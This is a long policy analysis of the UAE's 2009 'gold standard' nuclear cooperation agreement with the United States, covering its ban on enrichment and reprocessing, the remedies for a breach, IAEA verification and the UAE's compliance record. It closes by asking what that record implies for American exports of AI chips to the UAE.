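# The UAE's 2009 Nuclear "Gold Standard" Pledge and What It Says About Its AI Commitments

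## What the UAE promised in 2009, and why

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no nuclear reactors and wanted to build several. That year it concluded an agreement with the United States on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel on its territory, and to buy its fuel abroad instead. In a message printed with the agreement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), President Barack Obama told Congress that no partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. The agreement runs for 30 years, and specialists often call it the "gold standard".

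### Enrichment, reprocessing and the rules around them

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. In a modern plant, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which concentrates the uranium-235 a little more. The same centrifuges can produce weapons-grade uranium if an operator feeds the product through again, and enriching uranium to reactor grade already takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

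Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2007 that one reactor by itself "means nothing", but that a country with an industrial enrichment plant could make a bomb "within a few months". The quotation comes from *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (Blanchard and Kerr, 2009), a background report for members of Congress.

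While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel rods, which are so radioactive that nobody can handle them without heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant cuts up the rods, dissolves them in acid and chemically separates out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Some countries do this to recycle fuel, since plutonium can power a reactor, but the separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

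A country with reactors but neither kind of plant is therefore far from being able to build a weapon. Blanchard and Kerr note that a country could still use a civil programme as cover for buying equipment with military uses, but it would also have to build secret facilities.

The IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, keep accounts of it and let inspectors check them. The UAE joined the treaty in 1995 and has had a safeguards agreement since 2003, at first in a reduced form meant for states with very little nuclear material. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activities. Safeguards do not forbid enrichment. A state can run a centrifuge plant under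 inspection and stay within the treaty, so a separate promise not to build one has value.

That promise arose from a requirement of American law. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars major nuclear exports to a country until it has a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a "123 agreement". The agreement sets the conditions for trade but does not oblige anyone to sell anything, and each export still needs its own licence. The president sends the text to Congress, which has 90 days "of continuous session" to review it. The agreement then takes effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto that resolution, opponents would normally need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to block an agreement.

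### From policy paper to binding agreement

On 10 January 2008 the UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, called in the ambassadors of eight countries that sell nuclear technology and asked for comments on a draft policy. According to *UAE Evaluating Nuclear Power* (2008), a leaked confidential report of the meeting by the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi, the UAE was already committed to renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. So the renunciation was Emirati policy before the UAE and the United States negotiated a 123 agreement. American influence cannot be ruled out even at that stage, because Abu Dhabi was taking advice from a US firm, Thorium Power, which stressed its close cooperation with the US Department of Energy.

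The cabinet endorsed the policy in March and the government published it on 20 April, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), which is why later accounts date the white paper to either month. In it, the UAE gave up domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term foreign supply, and promised to accept the Additional Protocol. The day after publication, the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah, and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, met in Bahrain and signed a memorandum of understanding on nuclear cooperation that was not legally binding. Sheikh Abdullah said at the signing that he looked forward to negotiating a full 123 agreement, according to the UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates-US Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation in Peaceful Uses* (2008).

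Turning the policy into law took several drafts. A November 2008 version let the United States stop cooperating and ask for its material back only if the UAE set off a nuclear device. Wasson (2009), working from a copy of that draft, reports in *White House Signs Nuclear Cooperation Agreement With UAE* that two senior members of Congress, Howard Berman and Richard Lugar, found it too weak. The tougher text that Rice and Sheikh Abdullah signed on 15 January 2009, in the last week of the Bush administration, let the United States end the agreement if the UAE acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

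Wasson called the January commitment binding. Critics doubted this because the renunciation appeared only in the preamble, which they argued might not be binding. Arms Control Today's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009) describes their objection. President George W. Bush never sent the January text to Congress.

The Obama administration reopened the agreement, with the UAE's consent, to make two changes. Vann Van Diepen, the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, explained them at a hearing that October, which is recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Proposed U.S.-UAE Agreement on Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2010). The negotiators had added the ban on enrichment and reprocessing to the body of the agreement, as Article 7, and had barred American exports until the UAE's Additional Protocol was in force. When a senator asked whether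 these changes were merely procedural, Van Diepen called them "very substantive" but not "problematic". That fits the UAE's earlier position, since it had been announcing the same policy for more than a year.

Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg and the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, signed the new version on 21 May 2009, and Obama submitted it to Congress the same day. Congress's review period ended on 17 October. Earlier that month, the UAE had written the ban into domestic law as part of Federal Law 6 of 2009. The UAE cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

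### What the UAE wanted

The UAE publicly justified its nuclear program by its need for electricity. The white paper projected that demand would rise from 15.5 gigawatts in 2008 to more than 40 in 2020, and that natural gas could meet only half of that, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand* (2008). The government expected demand to grow by about 9 percent a year, up from 7.5 percent over the preceding five years. Officials saw drawbacks in the alternatives. Burning oil at home meant losing export revenue, coal was dirty and had to be imported, and they thought solar and wind could meet no more than 6 or 7 percent of peak demand by 2020.

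The UAE has some of the world's largest gas reserves, but it was not producing enough gas for its own power stations and was already importing it from Qatar. The economics are harder to judge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pointed out that the UAE had not released the cost model behind its conclusion, and that a country not enriching its own uranium would still depend on foreign suppliers for its fuel.

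Abu Dhabi was also in a hurry. Thorium Power told the American ambassador that the emirate had ten reactors in mind, at $6 billion each, with the first running by 2017, and that it did not want to wait for a joint programme with its Gulf neighbours. The official in charge, Hamad Al Kaabi, was 27 and the country's only nuclear engineer. Reactors, fuel, regulators and training all had to come from outside, and any sign of interest in enrichment would have made suppliers wary. The UAE did not have the technology it was giving up and could not have built it for many years, so the promise was easy to make in 2009. It would become harder to keep if the country became a nuclear power producer and began to want its own fuel.

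The UAE could probably have pursued its nuclear programme without American cooperation. France had signed a cooperation agreement in January 2008 and South Korea did so in June 2009, and Blanchard and Kerr thought it unlikely that an American refusal would stop the programme. American approval was valuable partly for political reasons. The United States was the UAE's main arms supplier among its close partners and used an air base there. In 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of more than $19 billion in possible arms sales to the country. The relationship had also been strained in 2006, when the state-owned company Dubai Ports World tried and failed to take over terminals in American ports. Some observers feared that a second rejection would do wider damage.

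Another motive was standing. Sheikh Abdullah told the ambassadors in January 2008 that he hoped others would see the programme as a model, and that the UAE wanted to show the region, Iran in particular, that "this is the right way to go forward". He needed to impress the ambassadors, so the remark doesn't prove private conviction, but it matches what the UAE went on to do. Carty (2014), in *Pride and pragmatism*, argues that the Emirates made the agreement a matter of national pride even after the United States offered Vietnam looser terms, though they resented the difference.

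### Worries in Congress

The loudest objections concerned Iran. American officials had long complained that traders in the UAE, especially in Dubai, passed sensitive goods on to Iran. Representative Brad Sherman wanted to delay the agreement until the UAE tightened its export controls. Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen introduced a bill that would require the president to first certify that transfers of weapons-related technology to Iran had stopped. The UAE had passed an export control law in 2007, but by September 2009 it had not yet issued the regulations to carry it out.

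Van Diepen answered that reactor equipment and fuel sold under the agreement were unlikely to be diverted, because they would be subject to licensing and IAEA safeguards. Smuggling through Dubai was an older and harder problem, but he argued that closer ties would make the UAE more willing to work on it. Critics countered that the United States would have less leverage once the agreement was in force.

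Senator Russell Feingold doubted that the promise would last. He argued that any country that relies on nuclear power will eventually want to secure its own fuel, whatever it says today, and that a future UAE government might withdraw the pledge. His example was Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States had helped to start before the 1979 revolution. He also asked whether other suppliers would have to cut the UAE off if it broke the pledge. The State Department conceded that a bilateral agreement cannot, as a general rule, bind third countries, though it expected the economic and political consequences of a breach to be severe. The pledge is limited because the UAE owes it only to the United States, even though it bans enrichment technology from any source.

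Other members warned of a regional nuclear race. A video of a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family torturing an Afghan merchant led Representative James McGovern to say he would ask for the agreement's rejection. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval in May, but Congress never enacted it. By July even Ros-Lehtinen was co-sponsoring a resolution in favour of the agreement.

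### How it became the "gold standard"

It is unclear who coined the name, but the UAE used it from the start. On the day of the May signing, the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) referred to the country's "new global gold standard for peaceful nuclear energy development". The phrase was Emirati publicity for the UAE's whole approach to nuclear power. Within a few years, American nonproliferation advocates had made it a benchmark for other countries. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2012) published a letter urging Obama to require the "Gold Standard" in every future agreement with a state that lacks nuclear weapons. The term now means a 123 agreement in which the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol.

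American officials had their own reasons to want other countries to follow the UAE's example. Several Middle Eastern governments were planning reactors, and Iran was defending its enrichment plants as part of a civil programme. An Arab state that chose to build reactors and import their fuel weakened that defence. At the January signing, Rice called the UAE's choice "a powerful and timely model for the world and the region", according to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*. Obama also used the word "model" in his message to Congress. The agreement gave Washington a further reason to insist on the same limits elsewhere in the region, since it confirmed that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms than the UAE.

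The officials who had to negotiate with those other states were more careful. Asked in October 2009 whether the agreement was a model, Van Diepen instead called it a "positive example" and warned that the same method might not work with every country. Jordan was already a difficult case. It had said in a non-binding memorandum that it intended to rely on the international fuel market, but Feingold understood that it considered its right to enrich non-negotiable in a binding agreement.

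The pledge has since become part of the debate over whether the United States should let the UAE have large numbers of advanced AI chips. In both cases, the UAE wants an American technology with civil and military uses, Washington controls the exports, and the UAE offers promises about what it will do with the technology. Those who favour the chip sales can point to the nuclear agreement as a hard promise that the same government volunteered and then accepted in law. But promising not to build a certain kind of plant is different from promising to control who uses thousands of chips, and Congress's complaint in 2009 was about goods passing through the UAE to others. Does the UAE's record on the nuclear pledge give good reason to expect that it will keep its word on AI chips?

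## How the ban on enrichment and reprocessing binds the UAE

To use the nuclear pledge to predict how the UAE will treat other promises, we need to know what it obliges the UAE to do and what the UAE would lose by breaking it. The 2009 agreement consists of 17 articles and an annex, the Agreed Minute, which has equal legal force. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed, Article 6 gives the United States a veto over the enrichment and reprocessing of nuclear material with an American connection, and Article 7 bans certain plants and activities in the UAE altogether.

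### The American veto and the outright ban

Article 6 is a standard term that Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires. Under it, both governments must agree before the UAE may enrich American-supplied uranium or reprocess used fuel that came from the United States or spent time in an American-supplied reactor.

The veto covers only material linked to American fuel or equipment, which leaves gaps. If the UAE bought a reactor with no American equipment and got a third of its fuel from the United States, the Agreed Minute would let Washington apply its veto to a third of the plutonium the reactor produced. If none of the fuel were American, Washington would have no veto over the plutonium.

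Article 7 closes that gap. The UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", wherever the equipment or uranium comes from, and it may not carry out activities there related to enrichment or reprocessing. The definition of a sensitive facility also covers plants that make plutonium fuel or heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium.

The ban also covers laboratory work. The UAE may not alter the form or content of plutonium, uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or any used fuel, except by irradiating it further. It needs American agreement even to cut open a used fuel rod for examination.

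| Activity | Article 6 | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching American-supplied uranium in the UAE | Needs US consent | Banned |
| Enriching uranium with no American connection in the UAE | Does not apply | Banned |
| Enriching American-supplied uranium abroad | Needs US consent | Does not apply |
| Enriching uranium with no American connection abroad | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The Agreed Minute tightens the restriction in the top row by requiring any enrichment of American-supplied uranium that Washington approves to take place outside the UAE.

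### How a policy became an obligation

The January 2009 text did not ban enrichment or reprocessing. It only let the United States end the agreement and, as Blanchard and Kerr add, demand the return of its nuclear exports if the UAE acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

That gave the United States a right without giving the UAE a matching duty. A lease can likewise let the landlord end the tenancy if the tenant gets a dog, without forbidding dogs. A tenant who gets one may lose the flat but has not broken the lease. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research body, drew this distinction in *オバマ大統領がアラブ首長国連邦（UAE）との原子力協力協定を議会に上程* (2009), a note on Obama's submission of the agreement to Congress. The note called the January wording an indirect restraint and the May wording a direct and explicit obligation.

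The penalties hardly changed between the January and May texts. In one respect the January wording was simpler to use, because possessing a plant was enough to trigger the American rights, whereas the final May text requires a "material" violation. The May text's advantage is that if the UAE enriched uranium, it would breach a legal duty and have to explain the breach to every other government it deals with. Unlike a right to end the agreement, such a duty can also remain in force after the agreement is over.

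The UAE's own Federal Law 6 contains a matching ban. Under Article 2, the design, development, construction and operation of enrichment or reprocessing facilities "shall not be permitted in the state" (quoted in U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi, 2009). The law also set strict penalties for violations and created an independent nuclear regulator. According to Blanchard and Kerr, the UAE had asked the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and France to comment on the draft.

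The domestic ban covers some plants that Article 7 may not. Article 7 binds the UAE as a state, so a lawyer could argue that the UAE would not "possess" a plant that a foreign company owned and ran on Emirati soil. The federal law bans such a plant whoever owns it. But the UAE can amend its own law without anyone else's consent, so the law offers little protection if the country's leaders change their minds. It might give some warning, since a government that wanted to enrich openly would probably change the law first. Van Diepen described the law to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations as "another potential tool".

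### What the UAE got in return

Because the UAE gave up making its own nuclear fuel, it must buy fuel from others. In Article 4(5), the United States promised to try to keep the UAE reliably supplied by taking whatever steps are "necessary and feasible", including timely exports. The fuel must be low-enriched uranium (enriched to below 20 percent), and Article 4 rules out any export of enrichment or reprocessing plants or their critical parts. Article 4 also limits the amount of fuel to what the reactors need. In setting that limit, the two governments must consider that the UAE cannot make its own fuel, which gives the UAE an argument for holding a reserve.

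JAEA considered the promise in Article 4(5) broader than the international fuel banks then under discussion. Those would help only when a supplier had cut a country off for political reasons, whereas Article 4(5) also covers ordinary supply. But Washington promised only to try, and Article 4 is not among the articles whose violation lets the other side stop cooperating or end the agreement. If Washington did little to help with fuel, the UAE could complain and ask for talks, but the agreement would not release it from the ban.

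The UAE also asked for a way to deal with its used fuel, and the Agreed Minute gives it advance American permission to ship the fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing. Normally it would need permission for each shipment abroad. The UAE must keep records, notify Washington of each shipment and confirm in writing that the material will stay within Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, under Euratom's agreement with the United States. Britain left Euratom in 2020, so the British option no longer fits that condition as written.

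State Department officials gave two reasons for agreeing. Giving up reprocessing left the UAE with fewer ways to manage its waste, and moving used fuel out of the Middle East had security benefits. They modelled the arrangement on an American agreement with Norway. The UAE's terms are less generous than Japan's, as JAEA points out, because the United States promised to let Japan's separated plutonium return. Plutonium from Emirati fuel cannot return without a further American decision, and Article 4 allows only small samples in any case. The consent does not oblige France or Britain to accept the fuel, and either Washington or Abu Dhabi can cancel the consent if it sees an exceptional proliferation or security risk.

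### What happens after a breach

Article 13 gives the United States remedies if the UAE "materially violates" any of Articles 5 to 10, ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or sets off a nuclear device. The United States may then choose to stop cooperating and to demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, together with any plutonium produced with them. It may also end the agreement with 90 days' written notice. Section 123 requires a right of return only after a nuclear explosion or the end of safeguards, so the violations covered by Article 13 go well beyond the legal minimum.

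If the United States exercises its right of return, it must promptly pay the UAE fair market value for the items once they have left the country. The right is therefore closer to a forced sale than to confiscation, which softens the penalty for the UAE.

Before acting on a material violation, the United States must consider whether it was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so. This might apply if a university laboratory dissolved a small piece of used fuel without permission. The United States judges both whether the violation was deliberate and whether it can be corrected.

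The UAE has the same rights against the United States, but no right to leave the agreement at will. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is looser, since a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The UAE could lawfully drop the ban before the 30 years are up only if the United States agreed to an amendment or seriously breached the agreement, and even a breach might not be enough because of Article 17.

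### Why the ban can outlast the agreement

The agreement's 30-year term ends in December 2039 unless the two governments extend it. Under Article 17(3), however, Article 7 and most of the other controls continue after the agreement expires or either side ends it. They last as long as any material, equipment or components subject to the agreement remain in the UAE or under its control anywhere, unless both governments agree that the items are no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

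This could keep the ban in force for a very long time. Used fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and countries often store it at the power station for decades because they have nowhere else to put it. If the UAE has American-supplied fuel in 2040, the ban will still apply, even though the United States will no longer have to help it find more fuel.

But the ban depends on the UAE still holding those items. Exports count as such items only if the receiving government confirms that they come under the agreement. If the UAE held none in December 2039, Article 7 would then stop binding it, and only its own law would prevent it from building an enrichment plant. How long the pledge lasts therefore depends partly on how much the UAE buys from the United States and what it does with the used fuel.

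### A worked example: the centrifuge hall

Suppose that in 2030 the UAE starts building a centrifuge hall. The centrifuges and the uranium it plans to enrich both come from outside the United States. The hall is still a shell and contains no uranium.

If the UAE began building an enrichment plant, Article 7 would almost certainly apply even before the plant operated. The article covers sensitive facilities, which include any "designed or used primarily" for enrichment. Even if the UAE argued that an unfinished plant is not yet a facility, construction is an activity relating to enrichment, which Article 7 also bans. Article 6 would not apply, because nobody would be enriching American uranium. The UAE would also be breaking its own Federal Law 6 unless it had already changed that law.

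The UAE's safeguards agreement does not forbid enrichment, so the UAE could stay within it by declaring the plant to the IAEA and letting inspectors in. Hiding the plant would probably add a second violation, which would concern many governments besides the United States.

Washington would then have to decide how serious the violation was. The UAE could not build a centrifuge hall by accident, so Washington would have no duty to give it time to correct the violation. Washington might still set a deadline, since its main aim would be to stop the work.

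The quickest step would be to halt cooperation. American officials could stop licensing exports of fuel, spare parts and technical help without the UAE having to do anything. The harm to the UAE would depend on how easily it could buy the same things elsewhere. The State Department conceded in 2009 that the agreement does not oblige other suppliers to stop as well.

The United States could also demand the return of American-supplied fuel and equipment, and of the plutonium in the used fuel. The demand would not cover the centrifuges or the foreign uranium, which would be Washington's main worry. A separate right in the Agreed Minute, modelled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt, lets the United States require the removal of enriched uranium and plutonium covered by the agreement whenever it sees exceptional proliferation concerns. Washington would not have to establish a breach first, so it could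 use this right while the two governments were still arguing about what the hall was for.

Neither right allows American officials to enter a power station and take the fuel. Emirati staff would have to unload it, pack it into shielded casks and let it leave the country. Fuel fresh from a reactor needs years of cooling before anyone can ship it safely, and a reactor that has run for years is too large and radioactive to send back in any ordinary way. A government determined enough to build the hall might refuse. That would be a second breach, and the agreement gives the United States no means of enforcing either obligation.

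Ending the agreement could backfire. If the UAE sent back every American item and Washington then terminated the agreement, Article 17(3) would no longer keep Article 7 in force. The UAE would lose its American supplies but would again be free to enrich. American officials would therefore have a reason not to use all their remedies at once.

Most of what deters the UAE from breaking the ban lies outside the agreement. In 2009 the UAE relied on the United States for arms and on foreign companies for every part of its nuclear programme, and building a centrifuge hall would have put both at risk. The agreement makes a breach easy to identify and hard to excuse, but it cannot ensure severe consequences if the United States or other suppliers prefer to ignore it.

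### Territory, treaty rights and the missing judge

Article 7 covers only activity within the UAE's territory. The UAE could buy a share in an enrichment plant in another country without breaking it, though it would still need American consent to enrich American-supplied uranium there. The territorial limit was probably deliberate, since Article 10 requires safeguards on nuclear activities under the UAE's control "anywhere", which shows that the negotiators knew how to write a wider clause. A share in a foreign plant is also less worrying than a plant at home, provided that the host country controls the machines and does not share the technology.

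Article 12 provides that nothing in the agreement affects the "inalienable right" of either country to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, a phrase from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments believe that this right includes enrichment. If they are correct, Article 12 appears to preserve the right to enrich that Article 7 takes away.

JAEA suggested two ways to reconcile them. The two governments might have meant that the right to peaceful nuclear energy does not include enrichment. Or the UAE might keep the right in principle while binding itself not to use it. The second reading fits the text better, since Article 4 refers to the UAE's "voluntary decision" to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and a country can only volunteer to give up something it is entitled to do. JAEA also saw a tension between a voluntary decision and a legal duty, but people often enter binding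 contracts voluntarily.

To escape the ban, an Emirati government could still argue that Article 12 overrides Article 7. The argument is weak, because it would leave Article 7 with no effect, and because Obama told Congress that Article 7 would create a legally binding obligation. If the ban ever lapses, however, the UAE can cite Article 12 to say that it never gave up the underlying right.

The agreement gives neither government a way to take such an argument to a judge or arbitrator. Article 15 tells them to resolve disputes by negotiation, consultation or other peaceful means, which may include an inquiry by experts such as the IAEA if both agree to one. The UAE therefore could not ask a court to stop Washington from cutting off cooperation on a flimsy claim. The lack of a judge would matter little if the UAE built a centrifuge hall, because the facts would be plain, but it would matter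 more if the governments disagreed over whether a research project was materials science or work "relating to" enrichment.

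## How international inspectors check the pledge

Article 7 bans enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE but does not specify an inspector. The IAEA does the checking, because Article 10 requires the agency's safeguards on all the UAE's nuclear activities. Its inspectors check that the UAE meets its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits enrichment under inspection, and they do not enforce Article 7. But if they can establish that a country has declared all its nuclear activities, they also know whether it has an enrichment plant.

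### What ordinary safeguards miss

Ordinary safeguards work like an audit. The government declares its nuclear material and supplies the design of each plant that will hold any of it. Inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the operators' records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. A power reactor is fairly easy to audit because its fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies.

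Ordinary inspections can reveal that declared material has gone missing. But a government that wanted a bomb could leave its declared fuel alone and secretly enrich other uranium. They cover only sites where nuclear material is present, according to an analysis of the US–Saudi nuclear agreement by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American non-profit. A workshop that makes centrifuges holds no uranium, so inspectors would not normally visit it. The discovery of secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea exposed this weakness in the early 1990s, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

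### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol also requires a government to declare research on enrichment and reprocessing, even if it involves no nuclear material, along with uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and relevant imports. The IAEA can compare these declarations with other evidence. For example, if a foreign supplier reported selling the UAE pumps suited to an enrichment plant, the agency could ask where they went.

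Inspectors can also visit these places at short notice. Under the Protocol's standard text, they must give the government at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which is too little time to dismantle a hall of centrifuges and clean it.

Under the Protocol, the IAEA can ask to visit a place that the government has not declared, but it needs a reason, such as an inconsistency in the declarations, and it normally gives the government a chance to explain first. Senator Robert Casey slightly overstated this power when he told the 2009 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that the Protocol allows short-notice inspections of "any facility".

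During a visit, inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths. A laboratory then checks the cloths for tiny uranium particles and measures their share of uranium-235. Enrichment plants tend to release such particles, which are hard to clean up completely. An unnaturally high share of uranium-235 suggests that someone has enriched uranium or handled enriched material. The Protocol also allows sampling over a wide area, but the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors must first approve the method.

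Inspectors who took samples in the centrifuge hall imagined earlier would find nothing while it was still an empty shell, and they would never see it in ordinary inspections if the UAE kept it secret. The Additional Protocol would make the hall harder to hide, because the UAE would also have to conceal the research behind the centrifuges, the workshops that made them and the imported parts, each of which gives the IAEA another chance to notice something wrong.

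### Ending the UAE's exemption

When the UAE signed the 2009 agreement, a small quantities protocol still suspended most of the detailed rules in the country's safeguards agreement. The State Department's proliferation assessment, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed with the 2009 agreement, put the limit for such an exemption at one kilogram of special nuclear material (plutonium or enriched uranium), and the UAE had none.

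The exemption suits a country with no nuclear plans. The UAE's would have ended once reactor fuel arrived, since a power reactor holds tens of tonnes. But until then the IAEA would have had few rights in a country hiring nuclear engineers and importing nuclear equipment. The UAE had also not adopted the stricter version of the protocol that the IAEA's board approved in 2005. The IAEA has since stopped drawing any safeguards conclusion for countries that keep the original version, because it cannot do enough checking there.

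The Agreed Minute therefore required the UAE to "terminate" its small quantities protocol and bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any nuclear exports under the agreement. No earlier American agreement had made the Additional Protocol a condition for exports. Such a condition is easier to enforce than a promise to act later because the United States can withhold the licence. Senator John Kerry asked whether all future agreements would include the same condition. The State Department replied only that it would "consider" whether a partner had the Protocol in force, and the 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia does not require the Protocol.

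| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2003 | The UAE's safeguards agreement takes effect |
| 8 April 2009 | The UAE signs the Additional Protocol |
| 20 December 2010 | The Additional Protocol takes effect |
| 16 February 2017 | The small quantities protocol stops operating |
| 6 September 2021 | The UAE and the IAEA formally cancel the small quantities protocol |

The first three dates come from the IAEA's list of the UAE's treaties, and the last two from the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021).

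The UAE met the condition on the Additional Protocol about a year after the 123 agreement took effect, but took much longer to end the small quantities protocol. Read literally, the Agreed Minute barred American export licences under the agreement until September 2021. The two governments might have treated the small quantities protocol as terminated once it stopped operating, but that would justify only licences issued after February 2017. For any earlier licence, the United States would have had to waive or overlook its own condition.

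The delay probably weakened inspections only slightly, because the Additional Protocol was already in force and Article 10 excluded the small quantities protocol from the safeguards on American-supplied material. But it is a small example of the UAE being slow to meet a written condition in full.

### If the IAEA cannot inspect

If the IAEA stops applying safeguards in the UAE "for any reason", the agreement also requires the two governments to consult immediately and arrange a replacement that gives equivalent assurance, either with the IAEA or between themselves.

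The Agreed Minute gives the United States its own inspection rights until it and the UAE agree that a new arrangement with the IAEA meets the need. American officials could review the design of American-supplied equipment and of any plant using American-supplied material. They could require records, send inspectors to check the material and equipment, and install monitoring devices. Another country with its own US nuclear agreement could join them if the UAE approved.

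The inspectors must be "acceptable" to the UAE, although it may not unreasonably reject them. The UAE can also insist that its own staff accompany them.

The fallback has two weaknesses that would keep it from replacing the IAEA as a check on Article 7. First, it would work best if the IAEA had failed for reasons unconnected with the UAE, such as a lack of money. If the UAE had thrown out the IAEA's inspectors to hide something, it would be unlikely to welcome American ones. Second, the American rights cover only equipment and material with an American connection. Inspectors could count the American fuel at a power station, but they would have no right to search for a centrifuge hall running on non-American uranium.

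The two governments regarded American inspection as a last resort. They did not expect the United States and the IAEA to inspect at the same time. If that happened, they would try to keep the overlap short and would prefer to restore "full and independent implementation" by the IAEA.

### The UAE's record

The IAEA's most favorable finding about a country is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material or that the country has undeclared material or activities. A country needs both an ordinary safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to qualify. While the IAEA is still evaluating a country, it makes a narrower finding about declared material only.

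The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for the UAE in its report for 2022, according to *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities*, a paper on the UAE nuclear regulator's work. The United Arab Emirates (2024) told the IAEA's member states that it had received the conclusion a second time, and the agency drew it again for 2024. In November 2026, Rasheed reported in *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year* that the conclusion for 2025 was the fourth in a row.

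The UAE's first broader conclusion came 12 years after its Additional Protocol took effect. Many countries wait a long time, so the delay does not necessarily indicate suspicion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that 75 countries had the broader conclusion, while the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. More than half of the eligible countries therefore have the conclusion, although *UAE receives IAEA's highest recognition for nuclear safeguards* (Al Hammadi, Gulf News) placed the UAE in a "small group".

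The broader conclusion does not by itself show that the UAE has kept its pledge. Japan has received this conclusion every year since 2004, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2026). Yet Japan has a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA accepts such a plant if the country declares it and uses it peacefully.

Showing that the UAE has complied therefore also requires evidence that it has declared no enrichment or reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United Arab Emirates*, a profile by an independent monitoring project, lists none. If the UAE has no declared plants and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared ones, it very probably has none.

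Finding no sign of secret work does not prove that there is none. Inspectors cannot search every building in a country, and they could miss a small laboratory more easily than a plant big enough to fuel reactors. The IAEA's conclusion also lets it apply what it calls integrated safeguards, which usually means fewer routine inspections at declared plants. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it relies partly on the conclusion still being true.

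The finding also covers only the year in question, so it doesn't resolve Senator Feingold's worry that a future government might change its mind. The latest conclusion doesn't cover 2026, when a drone strike on 17 May damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, the UAE's nuclear power plant. In June the IAEA's director general told the board that the conflict in the region was harming the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026). War can affect the result, as it has for Ukraine. The IAEA again withheld the broader conclusion for 2025 because it could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material, even though it found nothing suspicious and the obstacles were outside Ukraine's control.

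### An inspector from neither side

The IAEA's right to inspect comes from its own agreements with the UAE, and its inspectors work for neither government. The UAE has supported the agency's verification work with expertise and other resources since 2023, but this does not give the UAE control over the findings. The European Union and several of its members also support this work.

Independent inspection means the United States does not have to rely on the UAE's word, and it gives the UAE some protection against a false accusation. That protection matters because the agreement provides no judge. Before Washington uses its remedies over a safeguards violation, the Agreed Minute requires it to give "due consideration" to whether the IAEA's board has taken measures against the UAE. Washington could still act without the board, but it would have to explain why it disagreed with the inspectors.

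The United States can also learn more than the public does. The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about a country confidential, but if the United States asks, the UAE must authorise the agency to share information about safeguards on the two countries' nuclear cooperation. The United States must keep that information confidential.

The ban is also fairly easy to check. Article 7 forbids the UAE to have an enrichment plant for any purpose, so inspectors do not have to work out what a plant is for. Enrichment needs specialised equipment and leaves physical traces. Activities at the edges of the ban, such as a computer study "relating to" enrichment, are harder to check, but a study cannot produce bomb material. AI chips, by contrast, have no international inspectorate, and seeing a chip in its approved place does not show who is using it or why.

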